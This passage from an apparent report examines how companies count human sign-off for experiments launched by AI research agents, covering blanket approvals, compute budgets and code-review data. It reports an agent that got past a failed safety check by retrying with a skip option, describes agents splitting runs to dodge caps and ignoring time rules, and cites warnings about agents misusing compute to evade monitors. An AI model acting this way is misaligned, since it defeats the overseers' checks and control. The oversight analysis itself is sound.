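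### Three reasons for a missing sign-off

A run may lack individual approval because the company's policy didn't require it, because a broader permission covered the run, or because nobody gave the sign-off that the policy required. Only the last case violates the policy.

The first two differ only slightly. Suppose one company's policy requires sign-off only for training runs, so agents can launch evaluations freely. At another company, the head of research signs a memo permitting all evaluations until further notice. The agents do the same things at both companies, but at the second, a named person gave permission and can withdraw it. Whether such a blanket approval should count as sign-off for each run it covers is a separate question. To sort launches, an auditor needs something like the permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose.

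*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options reduce interruptions but silently widen what an agent may do. A researcher who chooses that option for one small evaluation may find months later that it also covered a large training run they had not meant to approve.

A required sign-off can be missing for innocent reasons. For example, when an agent repairs a crashed job and resubmits it, the approval of the original configuration doesn't cover the new run unless it allowed for repairs. More worryingly, an agent could bypass a request for sign-off, as one did with a safety check in an example that Anthropic adapted from its log of incidents. The agent's command failed the check before deployment, so it tried again with an option that skipped the check.

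A single figure for unapproved experiments combines all three groups. In this invented example, two companies each have 1,000 agent launches in a month.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual approval | 100 | 100 |
| Policy required none | 850 | 100 |
| Wider permission covered the run | 50 | 500 |
| Sign-off required and absent | 0 | 300 |

Both companies would report that 90% of launches lacked individual approval, although B broke its own rules 300 times and A never did. If they counted only uncovered launches, those with no approval of any kind, A would report 85% and B 40%, so B would look better controlled despite its 300 breaches. B could also eliminate its breaches by abolishing the requirement. The 300 launches would move up two rows, but the 90% would stay the same and the agents would behave no differently. Readers need all four numbers and the policy in force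 at the time.

### How often people say yes

People grant most permission requests from agents. Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode put the acceptance rate in Claude Code at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The rate for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may find plans easier to judge than commands, or they may have more opinions about plans. Either way, the same people who approve nearly every command can be demanding when asked about what the agent is trying to do, so a company that wants considered sign-off should ask about experiments rather than the commands that start them.

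Anthropic also tested whether people pay attention to the permission requests they answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

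This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%, because here the testers should have refused. It probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar result. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

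Repetition seems to affect approval outside the laboratory too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code from the agents would produce the same pattern, so these figures alone don't show that the reviewers had stopped looking closely. Even in their later reviews, they approved far less often than Claude Code's users do, which shows how much approval depends on the kind of request.

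None of these studies looked at people approving experiments. Reviewers may well think more carefully about a request to train a model for twenty hours on 64 processors than about a request to run a command, because such requests are rarer and the training would compete with colleagues' jobs for the same machines. They probably give less thought to the ninetieth request of the night for a five-minute run.

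### Approval without understanding

If people approve most requests without reading them, there is a case for leaving those approvals out of the count. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless. A researcher who doesn't understand an agent's output won't notice that the agent misread the question or faked a test. If the flaw gets into a trained model, it may be impossible to detect, and fixing it may mean retraining the model.

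They illustrate this with a fictional team whose software runs sweeps and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. Human reviewers have approved every change to the code. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the team's leader says the software leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. The team's approval records are complete but would not have revealed the problem.

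Mitchell and colleagues give a reason to think that careless approval can do harm. Developers often treat user approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that nobody questions. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill it requires.

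Approvals are easier to count than understanding. Each click approving a request has a name and a time attached, and two people who count the clicks in the same log will get the same number. To find out whether the approver understood the experiment, someone has to question her. Comprehension audits would do this for a sample of work, but nobody could do it for thousands of runs a month. A company that excluded approvals it considered thoughtless would also be grading its own staff, and it would have an interest in the result.

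Human approval still does some good, so "meaningless" is also too strong. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did badly, but they still stopped about one dangerous command in seven. A named approver is also someone to ask when an experiment goes wrong. Bodkin and colleagues themselves cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully.

### What code review can tell us

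To find out whether human attention is keeping up, Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. A change counted as reviewed if a human other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. They put the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in any one quarter into a separate group, which they call fleet operators.

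| Merged changes from | Reviewed, March 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, March 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI use detected | 78.0% | 78.8% | 3.90 | 1.82 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI use detected | none detected | 71.2% | none detected | 1.44 |
| Fleet operators | 48.2% | 19.8% | 1.35 | 0.80 |

For ordinary accounts, the share of changes that got a review hardly moved, while comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by more than half. This is roughly what perfunctory approval would look like, and a count of reviews would not show the change.

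Comments per line of code may have fallen for reasons other than reviewers losing interest. The median regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code as in early 2024, so a reviewer who wrote the same number of comments on a much longer change would have a lower rate. The line counts also include automatically generated files. Comments fell on changes without detected AI use as well, although some of those probably contained undetected AI-written code.

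The low review rate for fleet operators also needs careful interpretation, because Bodkin and colleagues defined the group by volume alone, so the rate is not direct evidence about AI. In repositories that were active throughout, the typical rate was about 40%. Even the gap between ordinary changes with and without AI disappears when they weight repositories by number of contributors instead of number of changes.

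Code review data is a poor substitute for data on experiment approvals. Review usually covers code that someone wants to keep, but an agent can launch a run from unmerged code. The review may then come after the experiment, or never if the idea fails. A single approved change to a sweep program can also lead to thousands of runs, none of which the reviewer has seen.

Developers who review code carefully may still approve their agents' actions without looking closely. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the rest it was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent the profession, but they suggest that a company with strict code review may not have strict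 control over launches.

It is best to count a perfunctory approval as sign-off if it meets the conditions, and to publish some evidence of the quality of approvals next to the share. Otherwise a company could lower its unapproved share by adding requests that everybody clicks through. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each request while approving just as many, and whether they disagree with the agent less as the work gets more complex. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. For experiments, that could mean an occasional request for a run that plainly can't answer its research question. The researchers warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may change their behavior to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a request open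 for ten minutes before approving it unread.

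## Approving many experiments at once: batch and blanket approvals

Nobody can carefully read a hundred approval requests a night, so a company that uses research agents has to let one decision cover many runs. A researcher might approve a whole sweep, or a head of research might permit every evaluation until further notice. The unapproved share for the same month of work can be zero or 100%, depending on whether runs covered by such a decision count as approved.

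### What the approver knew

A batch approval is one sign-off on a described set of runs. The request specifies every run, either in a list or by a formula that generates the list, such as "ten learning rates with each of five batch sizes". A blanket approval is a standing rule that permits a whole class of launches until someone withdraws it. The signer knows what kind of run the rule permits, but nobody has specified the individual runs yet, and some may test models that don't exist yet.

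Either kind of approval can cover many runs or few. Permission for 5,000 listed configurations is a batch approval, even if the approver only skims the list. An agent allowed to repair and resubmit any job that crashes has a blanket approval, even if only three jobs crash. Many permissions fall between the two, and four features help to place them.

| Permission | Scope | Duration | Number of runs | How it ends |
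|---|---|---|---|---|
| This grid of settings | Listed configurations | Until the grid is done | 50 | By itself |
| A Bayesian sweep | Stated ranges of two settings | Until the sweep is done | At most 50 | By itself |
| Any data experiment on the small model | One model, any change to its data | One week | No limit | By itself, after a week |
| All evaluations | Any test of any model | No end date | No limit | Only if someone withdraws it |

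An approval's scope matters most, because it determines how much two permitted runs can differ. Duration matters because a researcher can predict next week's runs better than next year's. Without a limit on the number of runs, an approver who expects ten a day could get thousands.

Being able to withdraw an approval is less useful than it seems, because short runs may finish before anyone withdraws it. A standing rule leaves more time to act, but it also stays in force when people forget about it, or when the person who signed it has left and nobody is sure who may cancel it.

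### How users of a coding agent come to approve everything

There is good evidence on how people move from approving single actions to approving everything, though it concerns users of a coding tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the tool asked for permission before each action, but users could turn on full auto-approve, which was in effect a blanket approval for one session.

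Anthropic compared the interactive sessions of all users who signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions each user had already had. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

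Anthropic interprets this as experienced users replacing approval with monitoring, which is plausible, but it also offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting that didn't suit them. The most experienced users were also unusually keen, and may have trusted the agent from the start. Someone who signed up in late September needed nearly five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published. Auto-approval is measured as a share of sessions and interruptions as a share of turns, so the percentages don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt.

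Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may step in less often because they have less to correct.

None of this shows how often researchers give blanket approval for experiments, since a coding session may launch many runs or none. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare it before release. But a large training run has used its GPU-hours by the time anyone can judge the result.

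Some permissions last longer than a session. Anthropic reported that by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run by an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same. Such a rule also covers every training run the agent can start from a Python file. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

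### Three ways to count

When a researcher gives a batch or blanket approval and the agent then launches runs within the approval's terms, the company has to decide which of those runs count as having human sign-off.

One option is to count every run under a batch or blanket approval as approved. Someone with the authority to refuse made a decision before launch, and people in charge of large projects normally decide by delegating. Asking that person to approve each run separately would add clicks without necessarily adding judgement. But a single memo permitting all experiments would then reduce the unapproved share to zero.

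A counting rule could instead require individual approval for each run. Reviewers would then only have to check whether a record names the run, not interpret the terms of a permission, and a company couldn't improve its figure by writing broader rules. But if a researcher checked every line of a fifty-run sweep and approved it once, all fifty runs would count as unapproved. Anthropic advises governments against requiring human approval of every action, because this would cause friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the evidence on careless approval supports its argument.

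The third option is to count a run as approved only if the approver could have foreseen it. This fits best with Chan and colleagues' use of oversight to mean informed control, because a person can't exercise informed control over a run she had no reason to expect. All the runs covered by a careful batch approval would count as approved, but very few of those launched under a memo permitting everything would. However, deciding what was foreseeable takes judgement, and almost any run can look foreseeable afterwards.

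An auditor can limit this problem by asking whether a competent colleague, reading only the recorded request on the day of the approval, could have predicted what the run would test and roughly how much computing it would use.

### Four test cases

The simplest case is a fixed grid. A researcher approves ten learning rates with each of five batch sizes, and the agent launches exactly those 50 runs. A counting rule that doesn't extend her approval to each run would count all 50 as lacking sign-off, which is hard to defend because she knew every configuration in advance.

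In an adaptive sweep, she approves up to 50 runs over stated ranges of the same two settings, and a Bayesian search program picks the values. Nobody can list the runs beforehand, but she could have expected any of them because the request gives the ranges, the maximum number of runs and the program's method.

Suppose instead that an AI agent chose each experiment freely, as in autoresearch. The person approving the runs could predict that there would be about a hundred, each lasting five minutes, but not whether the fortieth would adjust the learning rate or replace the model's architecture. Most of the runs would therefore lack sign-off under the foreseeability rule.

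An agent can also extend a sweep. Suppose the highest learning rate in the fixed grid scores best, so the agent adds ten runs with higher rates. The researcher approved 50 particular runs, so the extra ten are uncovered launches and lack sign-off under all three rules. Many researchers would have predicted the extra runs, since they would have done the same, but an auditor shouldn't treat a predictable breach of the terms as permitted. If the researcher had approved a search for the best learning rate that started with those 50 runs, the extra ten would have been both permitted and foreseeable, though a switch to a different optimiser would still have been neither.

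The hardest case is a year-old blanket approval for all evaluations. When the head of research signed it, an evaluation took half an hour on one processor. This month, agents launch 1,000 evaluations, and 900 of them run newer models on tests the company already used a year ago. In the other 100, the model being tested works as an agent for two days and uses hundreds of GPU-hours, which no evaluation did when she signed the approval. Under the foreseeability rule, those 100 lack sign-off. An auditor could argue for a higher number if the head of research had expected only 50 evaluations a month, because then she didn't foresee 900 either.

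| Case | Runs | Lacking sign-off if every run inherits | If no run inherits | If only foreseeable runs inherit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Adaptive sweep within stated ranges | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Grid that the agent extends | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Year-old rule for evaluations, one month | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

The first and third rules give the same figures in every row except the last. For a well-described batch, it makes no difference whether a company counts every run within the terms or only the foreseeable ones. The choice matters for blanket approvals, where the terms can permit runs the approver never imagined.

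### Standard changes in IT

IT departments faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed. A careless change to a server can cut off thousands of users, so many departments have a change advisory board that approves risky changes in advance. The board would be overwhelmed if it had to discuss every routine update.

ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, has a category of "standard changes", which don't need new approval each time. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing such work, defines them in *Change types* (2024) as pre-authorised, low-risk and relatively common. They must also have repeatable steps and a "proven history of success".

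The *Change Enablement Standard* at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes a catalogue of such changes. Staff can make a listed change without waiting for the board, but they must record it using a set template. The board reviews the catalogue regularly and may remove a change that repeatedly fails. EGI, a federation of research computing centres, considers a change for its list only after someone has completed it successfully. Under one of EGI's procedures, a change comes off the list after a single failure.

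These organisations let every change inherit the approval but are strict about which changes can go on the list. The University of North Carolina's *ITS Unit Standard on IT Change Management* requires formal approval for standard changes, which can be given "in advance by defined templates". Its board also audits these changes.

A company could treat some of its agents' runs this way. "Give each new version of the small model the arithmetic test" is a procedure that people can try out, write down and repeat, so one approval could cover every run. A change advisory board would presumably reject "all evaluations", because that doesn't describe a procedure.

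FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, gives wider permissions. Its draft standard, *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, asserted that a provider's authorisation includes the authority to make most changes without asking first. The rules it launched in June 2026, set out in *Significant Change Notification* (2026), sort changes by type.

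| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary software patches | No notice |
| Adaptive | An unusually large feature improvement | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Replacing a critical outside supplier | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards |
| Change of certification class | Moving to another class | Undergo a new assessment |

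FedRAMP can also require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval in advance. Similar rules for research agents would let them start small runs unannounced but require them to report unusual runs afterwards and announce very large ones beforehand.

However, sending a notice is different from getting approval. Each notice to FedRAMP must name the person who approved the change, so the government is leaving these decisions to people at the provider. If an agent sent a notice about its own run, the run might have no human approver and would then still lack sign-off. Providers also classify their own changes and must keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. An agent that classified its own runs would need at least as much checking.

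A more basic problem with the comparison is that an IT team repeats a standard change because it knows what will happen, whereas a researcher runs an experiment to find out. A new experiment can't have a history of success, although the procedure for launching it can. "Failure" would also need a different meaning, because an idea that doesn't work is a normal result of research. A class of runs should lose its approval if the runs overspend or disrupt other people's jobs, not if the scores are disappointing.

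### Protocols in research ethics

Research ethics is a closer comparison because it concerns work whose results nobody knows in advance. Under the Common Rule, a US federal policy on research with human subjects, an institutional review board must approve most covered studies. Once the board approves a study's protocol, or plan, the researchers can hold hundreds of sessions with participants without seeking approval again.

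eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) defines approval as a decision by the institutional review board (IRB) that the research may proceed "within the constraints set forth by the IRB". Researchers who want to change something must tell the board and keep to the approved plan until it agrees. The chair or one experienced member can approve a minor change without a full meeting. The board can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its requirements or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

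Researchers may change a study without approval only to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants. UW–Madison IRB's *changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* requires them to report the change within 14 business days, or five if the study concerns an investigational device. A similar exception might let an agent stop a run that was damaging other jobs, but it would rarely justify starting a run.

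Under such rules, the fixed grid and the adaptive sweep would be protocols, and approving each one would cover all its runs. The agent that wanted to add ten runs would have to ask first, though one colleague could give permission in a minute. The two-day evaluations would also need fresh approval if the original rule described only short tests. The Common Rule requires boards to review many studies at least once a year, but it generally exempts low-risk research that qualifies for expedited review. A company that copied this exemption could go years without reviewing its rule for harmless evaluations, and so might not catch the two-day ones.

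The policy also lets a government department award a grant before anyone has chosen the specific projects. No project may involve human subjects until a board has approved it, unless an exemption or waiver applies. Similarly, a broad research instruction could start a campaign but be too vague to approve any of its runs.

The closest thing to the foreseeability rule is in a different part of the policy, which lets people give "broad consent" to future research on their identifiable data or biological samples, including research nobody has planned yet. The description they receive must be detailed enough that "a reasonable person would expect" the consent to permit that type of research. The permission comes from a participant rather than an overseer, but the problem is similar because someone has to agree now to work that other people will choose later.

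The comparison with ethics boards has limits. Ethics boards protect people from harm, and most small training runs can't hurt anyone, so requiring fresh approval for every change might be excessive when the change uses only a few GPU-hours. Researchers working under a protocol also repeat much the same procedure with different people, whereas an agent may change the procedure itself every five minutes. If the agent had to wait for a reviewer each time, it could no longer work overnight.

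The policy requires boards to decide which projects need someone other than the investigators to verify that nothing important has changed since the last review. This safeguard may be even more useful for agents than for human investigators. For a sweep, a program could compare the configurations the agent launched with the file the researcher approved, which would be better evidence than the agent's own statement that it had kept to the plan.

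### Writing a permission that people can count

IT departments and ethics boards both let one decision cover many actions, which is a good reason to reject the rule that no run inherits approval. Their safeguards also suggest how to make the foreseeability rule less subjective. A blanket approval should describe the runs it permits, state how many the approver expects, name who can withdraw it, and set an end date.

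The head of research could, for example, narrow the approval from all evaluations to the company's twelve existing tests, run on any of its models up to 1,000 times a month for the next three months. An auditor could then, with little interpretation, count the 900 routine evaluations as approved and the 100 two-day evaluations as unapproved, because the two-day ones aren't among the twelve tests. A limit on computing would help too, but an approval can also set a computing budget without describing the runs, which raises other difficulties.

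Narrow permissions take more work, because someone has to renew them and agents will sometimes have to stop and ask. Some renewals will be careless, as any approval can be. But the head of research would decide whether to renew four times a year, and could look at the previous three months of evaluations each time.

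## Pre-authorised compute budgets

A pre-authorised compute budget is permission for an agent to use up to a set amount of computing on runs it chooses. It lets a manager limit the agent's computing use even when they can't describe the runs in advance.

### How a budget works

Suppose the head of a team gives an agent 2,000 GPU-hours to work on a small model. She caps each run at 100 GPU-hours so that one mistake can't use up the whole amount. The permission expires after two weeks. The agent has to ask her before any larger run. It also has to ask once it has spent 1,600 GPU-hours, so that she can look at the results while some of the budget is left.

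A program on the cluster can enforce these terms. When the agent submits a job, the program multiplies the number of GPUs by the job's time limit and reserves that many GPU-hours. It rejects the job if the reservation exceeds the cap or what remains of the total. When the job ends, the program deducts the GPU-hours used from the total and releases the rest of the reservation. Without reservations, an agent could start forty runs of 100 GPU-hours within a minute and commit twice its budget before the first one finished.

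### How many runs fit in a budget

Let B be the budget and c the average size of a run, both in GPU-hours. N runs then use N × c GPU-hours, which can't exceed B, so:

N ≤ B ÷ c

An agent that uses its whole compute budget, B, launches about B ÷ c runs, where c is the average compute per run. If it halves the size of its runs, it can launch twice as many with the same budget.

In the arithmetic campaign, each small training run used 40 GPU-hours, so a budget of 2,000 GPU-hours covers 50 runs. If the agent trains each model for half as long, the budget covers 100. Suppose the team also launches 50 agent runs that someone approved individually, and that runs under the budget count as lacking sign-off. The unapproved share is then 50% with the longer runs (50 of 100) and 67% with the shorter ones (100 of 150), even though the agent uses the same amount of compute under the same permission in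 both cases.

More generally, if S is the number of individually approved runs and the agent spends its whole budget:

unapproved share = B ÷ (B + S × c)

As c gets smaller, the share approaches 100%, however small the budget is.

A cap on run size doesn't limit the number of runs. An agent that uses all of a 2,000 GPU-hour budget in runs of at most 100 GPU-hours has to launch at least 20. If the head of the team lowers the cap to 50 to keep closer control, the minimum rises to 40, and the share of runs launched without approval may rise as a result. To limit the count, she has to set a maximum number of runs.

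### Whether a budget approves the experiments

There is a reasonable case for counting every run within a budget as approved because, as with a blanket approval, someone with authority gave permission before launch. With a small training run, the company often risks only the compute, and the approver knows the maximum loss. Similarly, a professor who gives a doctoral student an allocation on a cluster doesn't sign off each job, and nobody would call the student's experiments unauthorised.

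The argument against counting a pre-authorised budget as sign-off is that the person who approves it doesn't know which experiments will be run. A budget that allows a 40 GPU-hour run to test a new mix of training data also allows a run of the same size to train a model to hide its intentions from a monitor.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that an agent with bad aims could take compute meant for ordinary experiments and use it to study how to evade the systems that monitor it. They want companies to be able to detect agents "egregiously misusing compute" by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. This covers compute used for training, experiments and large amounts of inference (running a trained model). They say the safeguards should work even against an agent that tries to defeat them, unless there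 is strong evidence that the agent is trustworthy.

Clymer and colleagues list compute limits on experiments as one possible safeguard, along with monitoring and internal security. They don't ask for human approval of each experiment. They mention that international scientists have called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself or another system without explicit human approval, but add that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

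A pre-authorised compute budget would stop a huge secret training run but not a small one. It also makes "unauthorised training run" hard to apply as an example of misuse. If the budget permits whatever the agent chooses to run, a run is unauthorised only if it breaks the spending terms.

The case against treating a budget as sign-off is stronger for the unapproved share, because whoever approved a bare budget decided only about money. But these runs aren't uncovered launches either, since someone did permit the spending. A company should report them on a separate line, with the size of the budget and the amount spent. The budget's size is useful in itself because it is close to the stand-in measure that Pistillo and colleagues suggest.

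Many real budgets will also describe the work they cover. For example, "up to 2,000 GPU-hours to vary the share of worked examples in the small model's data" is specific enough for a colleague to predict the runs. A budget like this is a blanket approval with a compute limit, so the foreseeability rule can apply as it would to any other blanket approval.

### Splitting work to stay under the cap

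A cap gives an agent a reason to split up its work. Suppose an agent has to train one model for 300 GPU-hours under a cap of 100. It can train for 100, save a checkpoint, and continue in two more jobs of 100 each. The scheduler accepts all three because each is within the cap, but together they are one run of 300 GPU-hours. The agent needed sign-off for that run, and if it had none, the run is an uncovered launch. An auditor who counted jobs would report three launches within the budget.

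If the agent instead trains three smaller models on different data for 100 GPU-hours each, those are three separate runs. The agent has changed the research to fit the cap, and the approver may well have wanted it to do so.

Government purchasing has the same problem. US federal agencies can buy with much less paperwork below the "simplified acquisition threshold", which rose to $350,000 in October 2025, according to George Mason University's *FAROut September 15, 2025* (2025). The U.S. Code forbids agencies to split a larger purchase into smaller ones to qualify for the simpler procedures. GovWin IQ's *Navigating the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* reports that a recent rewrite of the purchasing rules kept the ban.

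*Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) examines how officials respond to the threshold, using federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. It excludes research and development, which has special rules. The threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 for the 2011 fiscal year. Before the change, contracts clustered just below $100,000 and dropped off sharply above it. Afterwards, the cluster moved to $150,000.

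Officials had mostly been shrinking purchases to fit under the threshold or giving them up, rather than splitting, for example, a $120,000 purchase into one of $100,000 and one of $20,000. The cluster was almost identical when Carril looked only at offices that dealt with a given supplier once in the year, and again when he looked only at those that bought a given product once. He also estimates that raising the threshold added more than 4,000 contracts a year, equivalent to 7.5% of those between $50,000 and $300,000. If splitting had been widespread, the number of contracts would have fallen, because officials would have had less need to split.

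Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, also found clusters just below newly introduced thresholds, most clearly in construction and services.

A company with a cap of 100 GPU-hours should therefore expect many runs of 95, and shouldn't assume that agents are splitting larger ones. Agents may still split runs more often than officials split purchases, because dividing a training run takes only a few lines of code, while dividing a purchase means preparing extra contracts and risking an audit. An auditor can check for splitting by finding jobs that continue from an earlier job's checkpoint with the same configuration and adding up their GPU-hours.

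A cap that is too low also causes problems. Carril found that contracts under the stricter rules performed worse after signing, on measures such as delays and cost overruns, and he put the best threshold at $345,000. Experiments differ from contracts, but a tight cap could similarly lead agents to run many experiments that are too small to answer the question.

### Budgets that agents have been given

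A single permission can produce thousands of experiments. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Prime Intellect, an AI company, let two agents, Codex and Claude Code, use its idle processors for about two weeks. The agents had to train a small language model to a target score in as few steps as possible, changing only the optimiser and related settings. They launched about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors, an average of 1.4 hours per run.

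Prime Intellect's staff intervened around 100 times, about once per 100 runs, and mostly to check what an agent was doing, so almost none of the runs can have had individual approval. Codex also stopped some runs before their learning-rate schedule had finished. Stopping early lets an agent fit more runs into the same compute budget, but it learns less from each.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports tests of 18 models on the same kind of task. Its 153 "runs" are whole agent sessions, each containing many training runs. A session had eight H200s for up to eight days, or at most 1,536 H200-hours. The article doesn't give the total number of experiments. At the earlier project's average of 1.4 H200-hours per experiment, a full session would have room for about 1,100.

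The agents were instructed never to stop or ask for input, so they had no opportunity to request more compute. People still decided once, after about 24 hours, which sessions to continue. They had started at least three for most models and kept only the most promising. Counting commands would also give the wrong total, because the command an agent uses to claim a record trains the same recipe eight times.

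Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set agents a less defined task. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling a language model's personality, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate.

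Each agent had six days, $3,000 to pay for its own model use, and separate GPU credits. The papers' authors helped set amounts they thought would be enough. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both resulting papers.

Neither agent spent half of its $3,000. When the researchers repeated one of the evaluations with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. B ÷ c is therefore an upper limit on the number of runs, and it will be too high for an agent that stops early or runs out of something else first. The original two agents also ignored written rules about how long to spend on exploration, which is a good reason to enforce a budget in software rather than through instructions to the agent.

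METR (2026) gave six agents continuous access to four machines with H100 processors for a similar speed-up task, and measured the combined cost of experiments and model use in dollars. METR reports that the agents ran many experiments, probably inefficiently.

| Project | What the agents could use | Experiments reported |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | Idle processors for about two weeks | About 10,000 |
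| Prime Intellect, August 2026 | Eight H200s per session, for up to eight days | No total |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Six days, $3,000 for model use and separate processor credits per agent | Hundreds |
| METR | Four H100 machines | "Many" |

A company that ran the first of these projects could report its 10,000 experiments as either approved or unapproved, depending on whether it counts permission to use idle processors as approval.

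### Subagents, renewals and leftovers

The amount of compute an agent may use can grow without anyone deciding to raise it. If an agent with a budget of 2,000 GPU-hours starts ten subagents and each inherits the same limit, the subagents can use 20,000 between them. Their budgets should instead be deducted from the first agent's. Prime Intellect raised the maximum number of Codex subagents from 6 to 50 after its first session. If each subagent had had its own budget, that change would have raised the total compute they were allowed to use about eightfold. Passing part of a budget to a subagent is not a new approval, because no human made the decision.

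If the two-week budget of 2,000 GPU-hours renews automatically, the head of the team has in effect permitted 52,000 GPU-hours a year, although the record shows her agreeing to only 2,000. The company should class runs after the first two weeks under a standing permission and record the date a person last reviewed it.

Kirgis and colleagues extended their two agents' budget by 24 hours as the original five-day deadline approached. Both agents had by then submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated a weak reject, along with plans for using more time. One agent used the extension to run a nine-hour test on three GPUs, or 27 GPU-hours. Because the researchers had these plans when they decided, granting the extension came closer to approving specific work than setting the original budget did.

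The approver also has to decide what happens to unused compute. If the agent has 1,200 GPU-hours left after two weeks and they carry over, the next budget is 3,200, an amount nobody chose. If they expire, the agent may waste them first. Carril treats contracts signed at the end of the financial year as a warning sign, because earlier research linked them to waste. An agent using up its allowance could repeat old runs all night and add hundreds to the count. It is better to let unused hours expire, without telling the agent to use them all.

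### What to charge to the budget

A new processor can do far more work in an hour than an old one, so a budget in GPU-hours allows more computation if the agent can choose faster chips. The projects above used A100s, H100s and H200s, so their GPU-hours aren't directly comparable. An approver can set the budget in hours on one type of processor and fix conversion rates for the others when she signs.

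If the budget is set in dollars, the number of runs it allows depends on how the company prices its computing. If the company charges nothing for processors that would otherwise sit idle, as Prime Intellect did, an agent could launch thousands of runs without using any of its budget.

The agent's own inference also costs money. In most of METR's sessions, experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost, so a budget that left out inference would have missed some of the spending. If one budget covers both and the agent spends I on inference, the number of runs is at most (B − I) ÷ c, with B, I and c in the same unit, so an agent that reasons for longer can run fewer experiments.

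Separate budgets don't remove this effect. In the shadow evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol had its own GPU credits, but it spent most of its $3,000 for model use testing different hypotheses before it began to scale up a promising solution. Kirgis and colleagues think this partly explains why its experiments were too small.

Inference should therefore count as spending, on its own line, even though it isn't a launch. Clymer and colleagues also want it tracked so that companies notice an agent using excessive inference to look for ways around its safety measures. An agent could do much of that without launching any experiments.

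## How the definitions change the reported share

We can most easily see which definitions matter by calculating the unapproved share for the same week of work under each one. This week is invented, with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

### One invented week

In this week, a company's research agents launch 1,000 runs and use 10,000 GPU-hours. Researchers approve ten large training runs individually and another 200 runs as four sweeps. The agents choose 500 more runs within a pre-authorised compute budget and launch 280 evaluations under a standing rule. The last ten runs have no approval. Each campaign contains only one kind of approval.

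| Group | Approval | Runs | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours in all | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
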